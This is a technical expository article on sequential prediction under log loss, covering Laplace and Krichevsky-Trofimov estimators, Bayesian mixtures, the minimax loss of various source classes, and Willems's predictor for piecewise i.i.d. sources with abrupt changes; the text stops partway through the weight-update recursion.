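# Piecewise i.i.d. and abruptly changing sources: when sequential prediction loss cannot vanish

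## Predicting a sequence and measuring the loss

In sequential prediction, a forecaster looks at the symbols so far, gives probabilities for the next one, sees what it is, and repeats. The symbols might be the rises and falls of a price, the letters of a text or the bases in a strand of DNA. Statisticians, information theorists and machine-learning researchers study how closely a forecaster who does not know the mechanism behind the data can match one who does.

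For many sources, the gap per symbol shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but for others it cannot. The standard example is a source whose symbols are independent but whose distribution changes abruptly at unknown times, like a coin that someone keeps swapping for another with a different bias. Theorists call such a source piecewise i.i.d. because its symbols are independent and identically distributed within each piece. The forecaster has to learn a new bias after every swap, so if the swaps continue at a steady rate, the extra loss from learning accumulates at a steady rate too.

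### Sources and predictors

Symbols come from a finite alphabet, which is {0, 1} in most of what follows. A process, or source, is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of symbols. The probability that the source μ produces a sequence beginning with x_1…x_n is written μ(x_1…x_n). The symbols may depend on one another in any way. A single fixed sequence is also a source, because a distribution can give that sequence probability 1.

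A predictor ρ is a rule that turns the past into probabilities for the next symbol. Multiplying its successive forecasts gives a probability for a whole string:

ρ(x_1…x_n) = ρ(x_1) × ρ(x_2 | x_1) × … × ρ(x_n | all earlier symbols)

Boris Ryabko (2008), in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series*, works through an example using Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each symbol before taking proportions. For the string 01010, the rule gives the successive symbols probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5 and 3/6, and their product, 1/60, is the probability of the whole string. Forecasts can also be recovered from the probabilities of whole strings. The rule gives 010101 probability 1/140, and dividing this by 1/60 gives 3/7, its forecast of a 1 after 01010.

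Every predictor is a distribution over sequences, and vice versa. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) builds its theory on this equivalence. The same set of distributions can therefore be treated either as mechanisms that might be producing the data or as forecasters worth consulting.

### Log loss, loss and the minimax loss of a class

The usual score for a probability forecast is log loss, which is −log2 of the probability that the forecaster gave to the symbol that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 0 gives an infinite loss. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over n symbols is −log2 ρ(x_1…x_n), where ρ(x_1…x_n) is the probability that the forecaster gives to the whole sequence. A deeper reason to use log loss, given in *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998), is that stating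 the true probabilities minimises its expected value.

The loss is also approximately the length in bits of a compressed version of the sequence. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, turns any predictor into a code, and Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995) show in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* that the code for the whole string is less than 2 bits longer than −log2 ρ(x_1…x_n). Conversely, any code that a receiver can unambiguously decode defines a probability distribution, so, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi put it, prediction under log loss and sequential compression are formally the same problem. Much of the theory of prediction therefore comes from papers about data compression, where the forecaster's excess loss is called "redundancy".

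Even a forecaster who knows the source pays log loss, because the source may be random. To leave that part out, define the loss of ρ on μ as the expected extra log loss over a forecaster who knows μ:

L_n(μ, ρ) = E_μ [ log2 ( μ(x_1…x_n) / ρ(x_1…x_n) ) ]

Here E_μ is the average over data that μ generates. Adding up the Kullback-Leibler divergence at each step gives the same number. This divergence is the sum over symbols a of P(a) log2(P(a)/Q(a)), where P is the true distribution of the next symbol and Q is the forecast. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are equal.

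The loss just defined counts only the log loss that comes from not knowing the source, and excludes the part due to the source's randomness. For a fair coin, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of one half has a log loss of 1 bit per toss. Nobody can do better on average, even knowing the coin is fair, so this forecaster's loss is zero. A forecaster who says 0.6 for heads has a loss of about 0.029 bits per toss, or 29 bits over a thousand tosses. If the source instead produces the fixed sequence 0000…, the forecaster who says one half still has a log loss of 1 bit per symbol, but a forecaster who knows the source has a log loss of zero, so the full bit counts as loss.

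Dividing by n gives the average loss L_n(μ, ρ)/n, which vanishes if it tends to 0 as n grows. Usually a forecaster faces a whole class C of possible sources and needs one predictor for all of them. The minimax loss of the class is

V = min over predictors ρ of [ sup over μ in C of ( lim sup of L_n(μ, ρ)/n as n → ∞ ) ]

V is the smallest long-run average loss that a single predictor can guarantee against the worst source in the class. For binary sequences it lies between 0 and 1, because a predictor that always assigns probability one half to each symbol never loses more than 1 bit per symbol. Daniil Ryabko (2016) proved in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* that for every class, some predictor attains V, so the definition can use "min".

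A stronger requirement than vanishing average loss is that the total variation distance, which compares the forecaster's probabilities with the true ones for every event in the infinite future, shrinks to zero. Daniil Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*, explains why no single predictor can meet this requirement even for all coins. To meet it, a predictor must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true source. For a coin with bias p, the event "the long-run share of heads is p" has probability 1, and it has probability 0 for every other coin. The predictor would therefore need to give positive probability to one such event for each p between 0 and 1. But these events exclude one another, so at most ten of them can have probability above a tenth, at most a hundred above a hundredth,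 and so on, which leaves nearly all of them with probability 0. Vanishing average loss is attainable for coins, since it requires only good one-step-ahead forecasts most of the time.

### A coin of unknown bias

Let C be the class of all coins, one for each probability p of a 1. Merhav and Feder point out that the obvious rule, forecasting with the proportion of 1s so far, assigns probability zero to a 1 if the sequence starts with 0s, so the first 1 brings infinite loss.

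Laplace's rule avoids this. After n tosses with k ones it gives the next toss probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

of being a 1. In Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) the rule appears in an example about the sunrise. Supposing that the sun has risen every day for five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, the rule makes it a bet of 1,826,214 to one that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace got there by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand and averaging over them. The average of p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) over that range is k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, which for 01010 gives 2!·3!/6! = 1/60 again.

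This formula gives a bound on the rule's extra loss relative to any coin. A coin of bias p gives any particular string with k ones the probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such strings, all equally probable, and their total probability is at most 1. So the coin's probability for the string is at most k!(n−k)!/n!, which is n + 1 times the probability Laplace's rule gives it. The rule's loss on any string is therefore at most log2(n + 1) bits more than any coin's, or about 10 bits at n = 1,000.

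The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule adds a half to each count where Laplace adds one:

(k + 1/2) / (n + 1)

It too is an average over all coins, with extra weight on biases near 0 and 1. Willems and colleagues prove that for every string of length n ≥ 1 and every p, the rule's log loss exceeds that of the coin p by at most

(1/2) log2 n + 1 bits.

The proof compares the rule with the coin that fits the string best, whose bias equals the proportion of 1s in the string. Let r be √n times the probability that the rule gives the string, divided by the probability that this coin gives it. Adding another symbol of either kind never decreases r, so r is smallest at n = 1, where the rule gives the single symbol probability 1/2 and the best coin gives it probability 1. Therefore r is always at least 1/2. When we take logarithms of this bound, √n becomes (1/2) log2 n and 1/2 becomes the extra bit.

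At n = 1,000 the bound is about 6 bits in total, or 0.006 bits per toss. At n = 1,000,000 it is only about 11 bits in total. The average loss goes to zero at the same guaranteed rate for every coin, so V = 0 for this class.

Laplace's rule has no bound of this size. Over 1,000 tosses of a coin that always lands the same way, it loses almost exactly 10 bits, while the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule loses 5.8. On a fair coin Laplace's rule does slightly better, with an expected loss of about 3.9 bits against 4.6. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule loses a little more on coins that are close to fair, but less on coins that almost always land the same way.

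Boris Ryabko reports a theorem of Krichevsky's that for every predictor there is some coin on which the expected loss is at least (1/2) log2 n, up to a constant. For an alphabet of m symbols, the bound is ((m − 1)/2) log2 n, or (1/2) log2 n for each free parameter. Roughly, the half arises because n tosses determine the bias only to within about 1/√n. About √n different coins can therefore be distinguished, and identifying one of them takes (1/2) log2 n bits. This is the loss from learning one parameter once. If the source changes its bias, the predictor incurs this loss again in every segment.

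### Mixtures and what they cost

Both rules are averages over coins, and the idea works for any set of predictors. A mixture predictor takes predictors μ_1, μ_2, … and positive weights w_1, w_2, … that sum to 1, and sets

ρ(x_1…x_n) = w_1 μ_1(x_1…x_n) + w_2 μ_2(x_1…x_n) + …

Predicting with this mixture is Bayesian forecasting with the weights w_k as the prior. At each step, the forecast is a weighted average of the components' forecasts. Component k's current weight is proportional to w_k times the probability it gave to the data so far, so components that have forecast well gain weight.

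The sum on the right is at least as large as any one of its terms, so ρ(x_1…x_n) ≥ w_k μ_k(x_1…x_n). Taking −log2 of both sides gives

−log2 ρ(x_1…x_n) ≤ −log2 μ_k(x_1…x_n) − log2 w_k

On every string, the log loss of the mixture ρ exceeds that of component μ_k by at most −log2 w_k bits. Averaging over data from any source ν gives the same bound for the losses, L_n(ν, ρ) ≤ L_n(ν, μ_k) − log2 w_k. With equal weights, the excess is at most 1 bit for two components, 10 bits for a thousand and 20 bits for a million, however long the sequence is. Ryabko remarks in his 2019 book that this simple trick can take a while to absorb, because the bound depends only on the weights chosen before seeing any data, not on the later weights, which keep changing.

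Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* also shows that a Bayes mixture predicts nearly as well as a predictor that knows the true source, for both countable and continuous classes. A countable mixture can cover an uncountable class. For example, a mixture can give each coin with a rational bias q a positive weight w_q. If the true coin has an irrational bias p, some rational q is close enough to p that using q instead adds only a small loss ε per toss. The mixture's average loss over n tosses is then at most ε − (log2 w_q)/n, and the second term goes to zero as n grows. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the average loss vanishes for every coin.

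The choice of prior weights can nonetheless determine whether the average loss vanishes, as another example in Ryabko's book shows. Let component k be the fixed sequence of k zeros followed by ones forever, and let the data be all zeros. After n zeros, only components with k ≥ n still agree with the data. If w_k is proportional to 1/k², those components hold a total prior weight of roughly 0.6/n, and the mixture's total loss at n = 1,000 is about 11 bits. If w_k = 2^(−k), they hold only 2^(−(n−1)), and the total loss is 999 bits. Although the components and data are the same, the average loss vanishes with the first weights and tends to 1 bit per symbol with the second, which is the loss from assigning probability 1/2 to each symbol.

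A class can have V = 0 even when no predictor can give a useful guarantee for the first n symbols, however large n is. Take all binary sequences that are 0 from some point on. There are countably many, so a mixture can give each a positive weight, and its total loss on any one of them stays below a constant that depends on the sequence. Hence V = 0. But for every n, the class contains sequences that begin with every possible string of n bits, so no predictor can guarantee a worst-case loss below n bits. Both hold because V takes the limit in n for each source before taking the worst case over sources.

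### Knowing the class, or competing with it

The results for coins were about loss, so they assumed that a coin generated the data. Laplace did not believe that sunrises were generated this way, and he added that the odds of another sunrise are far greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons. In the realizable case, the true source is assumed to belong to the class C, and the goal is small loss on every member of C.

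In the non-realizable case the data may come from anywhere, and C serves as a set of experts to compete with. The goal becomes small regret. The regret of ρ against an expert μ, on data from an arbitrary source ν, is

L_n(ν, ρ) − L_n(ν, μ) = E_ν [ log2 ( μ(x_1…x_n) / ρ(x_1…x_n) ) ]

and the regret against C is the regret against its best member for those data. The probabilities of the true source cancel, so on any given string one can work out the regret without knowing ν. The mixture bound is a regret bound: against component k the regret never exceeds −log2 w_k. So is the Krichevsky-Trofimov bound, since it holds for every string. Some limit on the experts is essential here. As Merhav and Feder observe, for any given sequence there is a rule that predicts it perfectly, and a forecaster who had to match every conceivable rule would have to foresee the future.

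Much of the work on prediction with expert advice uses a slightly different set-up, in which the data are an arbitrary fixed sequence, the forecaster may issue plain guesses instead of probabilities, and the set of experts is usually finite or countable. In his 2010 paper, Daniil Ryabko puts the two cases into one framework and adds a third between them. He illustrates all three with Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the present state. If the forecaster is sure that the data come from a Markov chain, the goal is a loss that vanishes whichever chain generates them. If the forecaster assumes only that some chain predicts the data well, the goal is a loss that vanishes whenever at least one chain's loss does. If the forecaster assumes nothing, the goal is to do as well as the best chain on any data. Ryabko proves that, for average loss, each goal is strictly harder than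 the one before. If stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, replace Markov chains, a forecaster can meet the first goal but not the third.

A forecaster can have small regret and still have a large loss. On the sequence 010101…, the best coin is the fair one, which has a log loss of 1,000 bits after 1,000 symbols. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule has a loss of about 1,005 bits, so its regret against coins is about 5 bits, and its average regret vanishes as the sequence grows, as the theorem guarantees. But a forecaster who knows the sequence has zero loss, about 1,005 bits less than the rule. Boris Ryabko describes a way to extend the rule to a larger set of experts, the Markov chains that look one symbol back. The rule runs separately on the symbols that follow a 0 and on those that follow a 1. Each of these subsequences is constant, so the total loss falls to about 12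 bits. The usefulness of a regret bound therefore depends on whether some expert in the set predicts the data well. When the source keeps changing, the useful set is often one whose experts switch from one simple forecaster to another.

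## All stationary processes and all sequences: how the size of a class matters

A forecaster can learn the bias of any coin with about 6 bits of extra loss over the first 1,000 tosses. The class of all stationary processes is much larger, and some of its members have unlimited memory, but it still has V = 0. The class of all binary sequences, which is also much larger, has V = 1, so no predictor can guarantee a smaller loss than always predicting one half.

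### All binary sequences

Suppose the data may be any fixed sequence of 0s and 1s, and take any predictor ρ. An adversary who knows ρ can build a sequence on which it does badly:

1. Compute the probability that ρ gives to a 1 as the next symbol.
2. If this is below one half, make the next symbol 1. Otherwise make it 0.
3. Add the symbol to the past and return to step 1.

Each symbol that occurs had probability at most 1/2 under ρ, so ρ has a log loss of at least 1 bit at each step and at least n bits after n steps. All of this is excess loss, because a predictor that knew the fixed sequence would have none. The predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol loses exactly 1 bit per symbol on every sequence, so V = 1. Daniil Ryabko extends this to any finite alphabet, proving that the adversary can force a loss of log2 m bits per symbol when there are m symbols.

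The adversary's procedure produces 010101… against the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, which never learns to predict this sequence. The forecaster could switch to the version of the rule that conditions on the previous symbol, which learns the pattern quickly. The adversary would then run the procedure against the new predictor and produce a different sequence.

Bad sequences are also common. The probabilities that ρ gives to the 2^n strings of length n sum to 1, so fewer than 2^(n−10) strings can have a probability above 2^(−(n−10)). The predictor therefore loses less than n − 10 bits on fewer than one string in a thousand. Its average log loss over all strings of length n is at least n bits, because choosing a string uniformly at random is the same as tossing a fair coin n times, and no predictor can have an expected loss below 1 bit per toss.

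### All stationary processes

A process is stationary if the probability of each string does not depend on its position in the sequence. Coin tosses are stationary, and so is a source that swaps coins at random moments according to a fixed law. In a stationary process, the next symbol may depend on the entire past.

Markov chains of order k, in which the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, are a step towards the general case. A binary chain of order k has 2^k unknown parameters, one for each context of k symbols. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule can be applied separately in each context, as it is for a chain of order 1. With k = 2, for example, the string 00101100111010 splits into 11 (the symbols that follow 00), 0110 (after 01), 101 (after 10) and 010 (after 11), and the rule treats these four sequences as tosses of four different coins. The first k symbols have no full context,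 so each gets probability 1/2. We call this predictor K_k.

The forecaster does not know the order, and a stationary process need not have a finite one. In 1988 Boris Ryabko solved this problem by mixing all the orders. In his 2008 account the mixture is

R(x_1…x_n) = ω_1 K_0(x_1…x_n) + ω_2 K_1(x_1…x_n) + ω_3 K_2(x_1…x_n) + …

with weights ω_i = 1/log2(i+1) − 1/log2(i+2), which begin 0.369, 0.131, 0.069. Any other positive weights that sum to 1 would also work. For strings of two symbols, R gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.296 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 0.204 each. The difference comes from K_0, which expects a repeat after seeing one symbol. The higher orders have learned nothing yet and treat the four strings alike.

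To see why the average loss of R vanishes on a stationary process μ, fix any order k. Let h_k be the log loss per symbol of a forecaster who knows the statistics of μ but looks back only k symbols. Looking further back never hurts such a forecaster, so h_k falls, or stays level, as k grows. Its limit h_∞ is the long-run log loss per symbol of a forecaster who knows μ and uses the whole past. The average loss of R then satisfies

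L_n(μ, R)/n ≤ [ −log2 ω_(k+1) + k + 2^k ((1/2) log2 n + 1) ] / n + (h_k − h_∞)

The first term in the square brackets is the loss from giving order k only part of the total weight, about 1.4 bits for k = 0 and 7 bits for k = 10. The k bits cover the first k symbols. The last term is the loss from learning 2^k biases, each counted as for a single coin. For a fixed k, everything in the brackets grows more slowly than n, so its contribution per symbol tends to 0. Only h_k − h_∞ remains, which is the loss per symbol from ignoring everything more than k symbols back. The inequality holds for every k at once, and a large enough k makes h_k − h_∞ arbitrarily small, so the average loss tends to 0.

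The amount of data limits how much memory a model can usefully have. At n = 1,000,000, learning a chain of order 10 adds at most about 11,200 bits to the loss, or 0.011 bits per symbol. At order 20 there are more contexts than symbols, and the bound exceeds 1 bit per symbol, so it is useless.

If the source is a chain of finite order k, Boris Ryabko shows that the loss of R is at most about 2^k (1/2) log2 n bits, up to a constant, and that no predictor can do better on every chain of that order. Not knowing the order therefore adds only a constant number of bits to the loss. For these chains, R's individual forecasts also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

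The proof requires little more than that the extra loss from learning grows more slowly than n for each fixed order. *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020) states the result in this general form and applies it to hidden Markov models, where the symbols depend on a state the forecaster does not see. The resulting mixture is computable but far too slow for practical use.

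Data compressors can also be turned into predictors. A universal code has a compressed length per symbol that approaches h_∞ for every source that is stationary and ergodic (almost every run of an ergodic source shows the same long-run frequencies). Boris Ryabko proves that giving each string a probability proportional to 2^(−compressed length) yields a predictor whose average loss vanishes on all these sources. He suggests using ordinary file compressors this way to forecast real data such as exchange rates. The result needs a finite alphabet, because with infinitely many symbols and no further condition on the source, no predictor's average loss vanishes on every source.

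### No common rate, and errors that never stop

For coins, one bound on the loss at n = 1,000 covers every bias, but for stationary processes there is no useful bound of this kind. Repeating any binary string s of length n forever, starting at a random point of the cycle, gives a stationary process. A forecaster who knows s has a total log loss of at most log2 n bits, because only the starting point is unknown. If s is chosen uniformly from all 2^n strings, the first n symbols are equally likely to be any string, so a predictor that does not know s has an average log loss of at least n bits. For at least one s, its loss therefore exceeds that of the forecaster who knows s by at least n − log2 n bits, which at n = 1,000 is 990 bits out of a possible 1,000.

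R's average loss on that process eventually goes to zero, but by then a process with a longer cycle gives an equally large loss. The average loss vanishes on every stationary process, but nobody can say in advance how much data this will take. Boris Ryabko shows that R is as good as possible in this respect. If some predictor's average loss goes to zero at a common rate over a set of stationary ergodic processes, so does R's.

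Average loss can vanish even if a predictor keeps making bad forecasts, as long as they become rare. No predictor can avoid such forecasts on every stationary process. Bailey proved this in 1976 but did not publish the proof, and Boris Ryabko only sketched his own in a 1988 paper. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998) simplified Ryabko's argument and published it in full in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*. They show that for every predictor there is a stationary ergodic binary process on which, with probability at least 1/8, the forecast differs from the true probability by at least 1/4 infinitely often.

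The process has a hidden counter that always moves from 0 to 1 to 2. From 2 onwards, each step raises it by one or resets it to 0, with probability 1/2 each. The forecaster sees only a symbol assigned to the counter's current value. The symbol is 0 for values 0 and 1, and 1 for even values from 2 upwards. An adversary chooses the symbols for odd values from 3 upwards, one at a time, after studying the predictor.

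When a counter that started at 0 first reaches an even position 2k, the forecaster can work out its position from the symbols so far. The counter then either returns to 0, where the symbol is 0, or moves to 2k + 1, whose symbol has never appeared. The true probability that the next symbol is 1 is therefore 0 if the adversary assigns a 0 to position 2k + 1, and 1/2 if it assigns a 1. The forecaster cannot distinguish these cases from the data so far. The adversary assigns a 0 if the forecast probability of a 1 is at least 1/4, and a 1 otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 1/4.

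The forecast depends on the path the counter took, so the adversary can only choose the more probable of the two cases. The counter starts at 0 with probability 1/4, so the more probable case has probability at least 1/8, which gives the 1/8 in the theorem.

The counter eventually reaches every position, so the forecaster keeps encountering new traps. But the first visit to position 2k comes after roughly 4^k steps, so there are only about ten new traps in the first million symbols, far too few to affect the average loss.

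Boris Ryabko's version of the theorem is stronger in one way. For any δ > 0, he finds a process on which, with probability 1, the expected extra log loss at a single step is at least 1/2 − δ bits infinitely often.

Györfi and colleagues also explain what remains possible. A forecaster can make the probability of a large error at time n tend to 0 as n grows, so bad forecasts become rare even though they never stop. Convergence with probability 1 is possible if the forecaster estimates the probabilities for one fixed symbol from longer and longer stretches of the past before it, a problem that Ornstein solved in 1978. It is also possible at every step if the forecaster only has to match the best forecast based on the last N symbols, for a fixed N, since simple frequency counts are enough. The difficulty arises when the forecaster must take an unlimited past into account and also predict a new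 symbol at every step.

### Classes of fixed sequences

Classes of fixed sequences with some regularity lie between these extremes. Daniil Ryabko considers all binary sequences in which the share of 1s tends to 1/3. A predictor that always gives a 1 probability 1/3 has a log loss of 1.58 bits on each 1 and 0.58 bits on each 0, so its average loss tends to h(1/3), about 0.918 bits per symbol.

No predictor can guarantee a long-run average log loss below h(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits per symbol on this class. Suppose the sequence comes from independent tosses of a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3. With probability 1, its share of 1s tends to 1/3, so it belongs to the class. Predicting the true probabilities minimizes expected log loss, so every predictor's expected loss is at least h(1/3) per toss. Therefore, for every predictor, some sequences in the class give a long-run average of at least h(1/3),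 and V = h(1/3).

The same predictor has zero loss if the source is the coin, but if we treat the sequence as fixed, the loss equals the coin's entropy. If the share of 1s tends to 1/2 instead, V is 1, the same as for all sequences. If it tends to 1/100, V is about 0.08.

Some mixture of countably many members of a class always attains V, so a mixture of fixed sequences must achieve 0.918 here, even though each component gives probability 0 to anything that departs from its own sequence. Daniil Ryabko's construction works because only finitely many strings have length n, and about 2^(0.918n) of them have a share of 1s close to 1/3. For each of these strings, it takes one sequence in the class that begins with that string, and it weights the chosen sequences equally. When n is large enough, any sequence in the class has a share of 1s close to 1/3 in its first n symbols. One of the chosen sequences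 then matches those symbols, and its weight limits the mixture's loss on them to about 0.918n bits. Mixing over many values of n gives a predictor that works at all times.

A tighter restriction brings V down to 0. Let the class contain all sequences with fewer than √n zeros among the first n symbols, for every n. There are uncountably many of them. Now take a predictor that gives a zero at step t the probability 1/(t + 1). Each zero costs at most log2(n + 1) bits, and there are fewer than √n of them. The ones cost at most log2(n + 1) bits altogether, because at step t a one costs log2((t + 1)/t) and these terms telescope. The total loss is then below

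(√n + 1) log2(n + 1)

which is about 20,000 bits at n = 1,000,000, or 0.02 bits per symbol, and the average goes to zero. The zeros may still come at completely arbitrary times. What makes the class predictable is that they become rare enough for the cost of locating them to be negligible.

### Countable classes and computable processes

V = 0 for every countable class, because a mixture can give every member a positive weight. The mixture's forecasts even satisfy the total variation requirement, which no predictor can meet for all coins.

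In 1978, Ray Solomonoff applied this idea to all computable processes, those for which some program calculates the probability of any string to any desired precision. The class is countable because there are only countably many programs, yet it includes nearly every model anyone has written down. It contains the coins and Markov chains with computable parameters, and every sequence that a program can print, such as the binary digits of π. Suppose the mixture gives a process with an ℓ-bit program the weight 2^(−ℓ). (The weights sum to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.) The mixture's total loss on that process, relative to a forecaster who knows the process, is then at most ℓ bits, however long the sequence. Like the mixture over rational biases, it also predicts the coins outside its class, here those with uncomputable biases.

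However, no program can compute this predictor, as the adversary argument shows. Suppose some computable predictor had vanishing average loss on every computable process. The adversary could run that program and choose the less likely symbol at each step, up to an arbitrarily small rounding error. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence it produces is computable and belongs to the class. But the predictor loses about 1 bit per symbol on this sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

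Daniil Ryabko writes in his book that predicting all computable processes is the ultimate goal only for someone who believes that all the probabilities in the world are computable. Boris Ryabko's mixture R can have a large loss on the digits of π, which are computable, but it also handles stationary processes that no program describes, and a computer can run it.

### Counting tests

Countable classes have V = 0, but so do many uncountable ones, so the number of members in a class does not determine whether it is predictable. A better approach is to count the different ways the members can behave over the first n symbols. Daniil Ryabko's *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) gives two tests based on this idea.

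For the simpler test, let c_n be the sum, over all strings of length n, of the highest probability that any member of the class gives the string. If log2 c_n grows more slowly than n, then V = 0. For a class of fixed sequences, c_n is the number of different strings of length n with which they can begin. For coins, c_n is at most n + 1, so V = 0. For all binary sequences it is 2^n, and for stationary processes it is at least 2^n/n, because for each string some repeating process gives it a probability of at least 1/n.

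The proof builds the predictor from one distribution for each length n, which gives every string its maximum probability divided by c_n. No member of the class can beat this distribution by more than log2 c_n bits on any string of length n. The distributions for different lengths can be inconsistent, however. If a class consists of three sequences that begin 00, 01 and 11, the distribution for length 1 assigns probability 1/2 to a 0, but the one for length 2 assigns a total of 2/3 to strings that begin with 0. Ryabko therefore continues each distribution with zeros after its length n and mixes them all, with weights proportional to 1/n². This adds 2 log2 n + 0.7 bits to the bound, or about 21 bits at n = 1,000.

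The other test uses channel capacity, a concept from information theory. Choose a source from the class at random, according to some prior, and let it produce n symbols. On average, these symbols reveal a certain number of bits about which source was chosen. The capacity C_n is the largest such number over all priors. In symbols,

C_n = sup over P of Σ P(μ) L_n(μ, ρ_P)

where P is a prior on finitely many members of the class and ρ_P is the mixture with weights P. Boris Ryabko and Robert Gallager showed in the 1970s that C_n equals the smallest worst-case total loss that any predictor can guarantee for exactly n symbols. One half of this is easy to see. A predictor's worst-case loss is at least its average loss under P, and the mixture ρ_P has the smallest average of all.

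The best predictor for n symbols depends on n, but the mixing trick works here too. Daniil Ryabko obtains a single predictor whose loss at every n, on every member, is at most C_n plus a term of order log n. If C_n/n tends to 0, therefore, V = 0. Sublinear capacity is sufficient for vanishing loss, but it is not necessary, as a comparison of the classes in this section shows:

| Class | V | Capacity C_n in bits |
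|---|---|---|
| All coins | 0 | (1/2) log2 n, up to a constant |
| Fewer than √n zeros among the first n symbols | 0 | less than (√n + 1) log2(n + 1) |
| Sequences that are 0 from some time on | 0 | n |
| All computable processes | 0 | n |
| All stationary processes | 0 | between n − log2 n and n |
| Share of 1s tends to 1/3 | 0.918 | n |
| All binary sequences | 1 | n |

Classes with a capacity of n or nearly n can have a V of 0, 0.918 or 1. Capacity depends on the worst member of the class at each fixed n, so a regularity that appears only in the long run, such as a share of 1s that tends to 1/3, can lower V without lowering capacity. The average loss can vanish at a common rate across a class exactly when the capacity is sublinear in n.

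Optimising for each n separately can even be harmful. For the class of sequences that are 0 from some time on, no predictor has a smaller worst-case loss at any given n than the one that always assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol. But this predictor loses 1 bit on every symbol, even though V = 0 for this class.

V = 0 if countably many members of the class come arbitrarily close to all the others, where "close" means a small average loss when one member predicts another. Stationary processes meet this condition because Markov chains with rational parameters come arbitrarily close to all of them. But the condition is not necessary either. In the class with fewer than √n zeros, any two different sequences are infinitely far apart, since each gives the other probability 0, and still V = 0. For total variation, Ryabko proves that the corresponding condition is both necessary and sufficient.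 For average loss, his 2019 book reports no known condition that is both, apart from trivial ones.

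## A source that changes only a few times

Suppose someone tosses a coin 300 times and then swaps it for a coin with a different bias. This source is not stationary, because the probability of a 1 depends on the position in the sequence. But it has only three unknowns: the two biases and the time of the swap. Learning them adds a number of bits to the loss that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so this added loss per symbol goes to zero.

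In general, a binary piecewise i.i.d. source of length T has J change times, each of which starts a new segment. The forecaster doesn't know the biases, the change times, or the number of changes. Shtar'kov's *Switching Discrete Sources and Their Universal Encoding* (1992) bounded the loss for several families of such sources by giving each string its highest probability under any source in the class, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. A year later, Neri Merhav established how much loss is unavoidable. Frans Willems's *Coding for a Binary Independent Piecewise-Identically-Distributed Source* (1996) gave two predictors that a computer can run.

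Willems's example has 1,000 symbols. The probability of a 1 is 0.9 at first, 0.0 from symbol 301, 0.5 from symbol 401 and 0.2 from symbol 601. A forecaster who knows these probabilities and when they change has an expected log loss of about 629 bits. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, run over the whole sequence, treats the four segments as one source with a probability near 0.45 and loses about 368 bits more. A forecaster who knew only the change times could restart the rule at each one and would lose at most 20 bits more than the 629. Nearly all of the 368 bits therefore come from using old symbols that no longer apply. The aim is to get close to the 20 bits without knowing the change times.

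### Mixing over every pattern of changes

A new segment can begin at any time from 2 to T, so there are 2^(T−1) possible patterns of changes. Each pattern defines a predictor that runs the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule and resets its counts to zero at each change. Willems's predictor is a mixture of all these predictors.

The mixture bound includes a term equal to −log2 of the weight of the true pattern. With equal weights, this term is T − 1 bits for every pattern, or 999 bits in the example, which is worse than ignoring the changes. The weights therefore have to favour patterns with few changes, but the forecaster does not know how many changes there are.

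Willems's solution is to treat "change" and "no change" as the symbols of another binary sequence, and to assign probabilities to it with the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule as well. He does this in two ways. In one version the rule runs without interruption. If there have been j changes before time t, the probability of a change at t is

(j + 1/2) / (t − 1)

because there were t − 2 earlier opportunities for a change. In the other version the rule itself restarts after every change. If the current segment began at time b, the probability of a change at t is

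(1/2) / (t − b)

The two formulas can give very different values. Just after the third change in the example, at symbol 602, the uninterrupted rule gives a probability of 3.5/601, or about 0.006, for another change. The restarted rule gives 1/2, because it ignores earlier segments and there have been no symbols without a change since the last one. By symbol 1,000, the uninterrupted rule gives the higher probability, about 0.0035 compared with 0.0013 for the restarted rule. Neither formula uses T, so the forecaster need not know the sequence's length in advance.

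Multiplying the probabilities of "change" or "no change" along a pattern gives the weight of that pattern.

### Merging patterns that forecast alike

For 1,000 symbols there are about 5 × 10^300 patterns, far too many to add up one by one. But the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule uses only the symbols in the current segment, so all patterns whose latest change is at time b give the same forecast for the next symbol. With the restarted rule they also give the same probability of the next change. The forecaster can therefore add their weights together and keep a single number for each possible starting time.

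Let W_t(b) be the combined contribution, after t symbols, of all patterns whose current segment began at b. Each pattern contributes its weight times the probability it gave to the data. When symbol x_t arrives, the update for a segment that continues is

W_t(b) = W_(t−1)(b) × (1 − (1/2)/(t − b)) × (forecast of x_t from symbols b to t − 1)

and for a segment that begins at t it is

W_t(t) = 1/2 × [ sum over b < t of W_(t−1)(b) × (1/2)/(t − b) ]

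The leading factor 1/2 is the probability that a fresh Krichevsky-Trofimov rule assigns to either symbol. The sum of W_t(b) over all b is the probability that the mixture assigns to the whole string.

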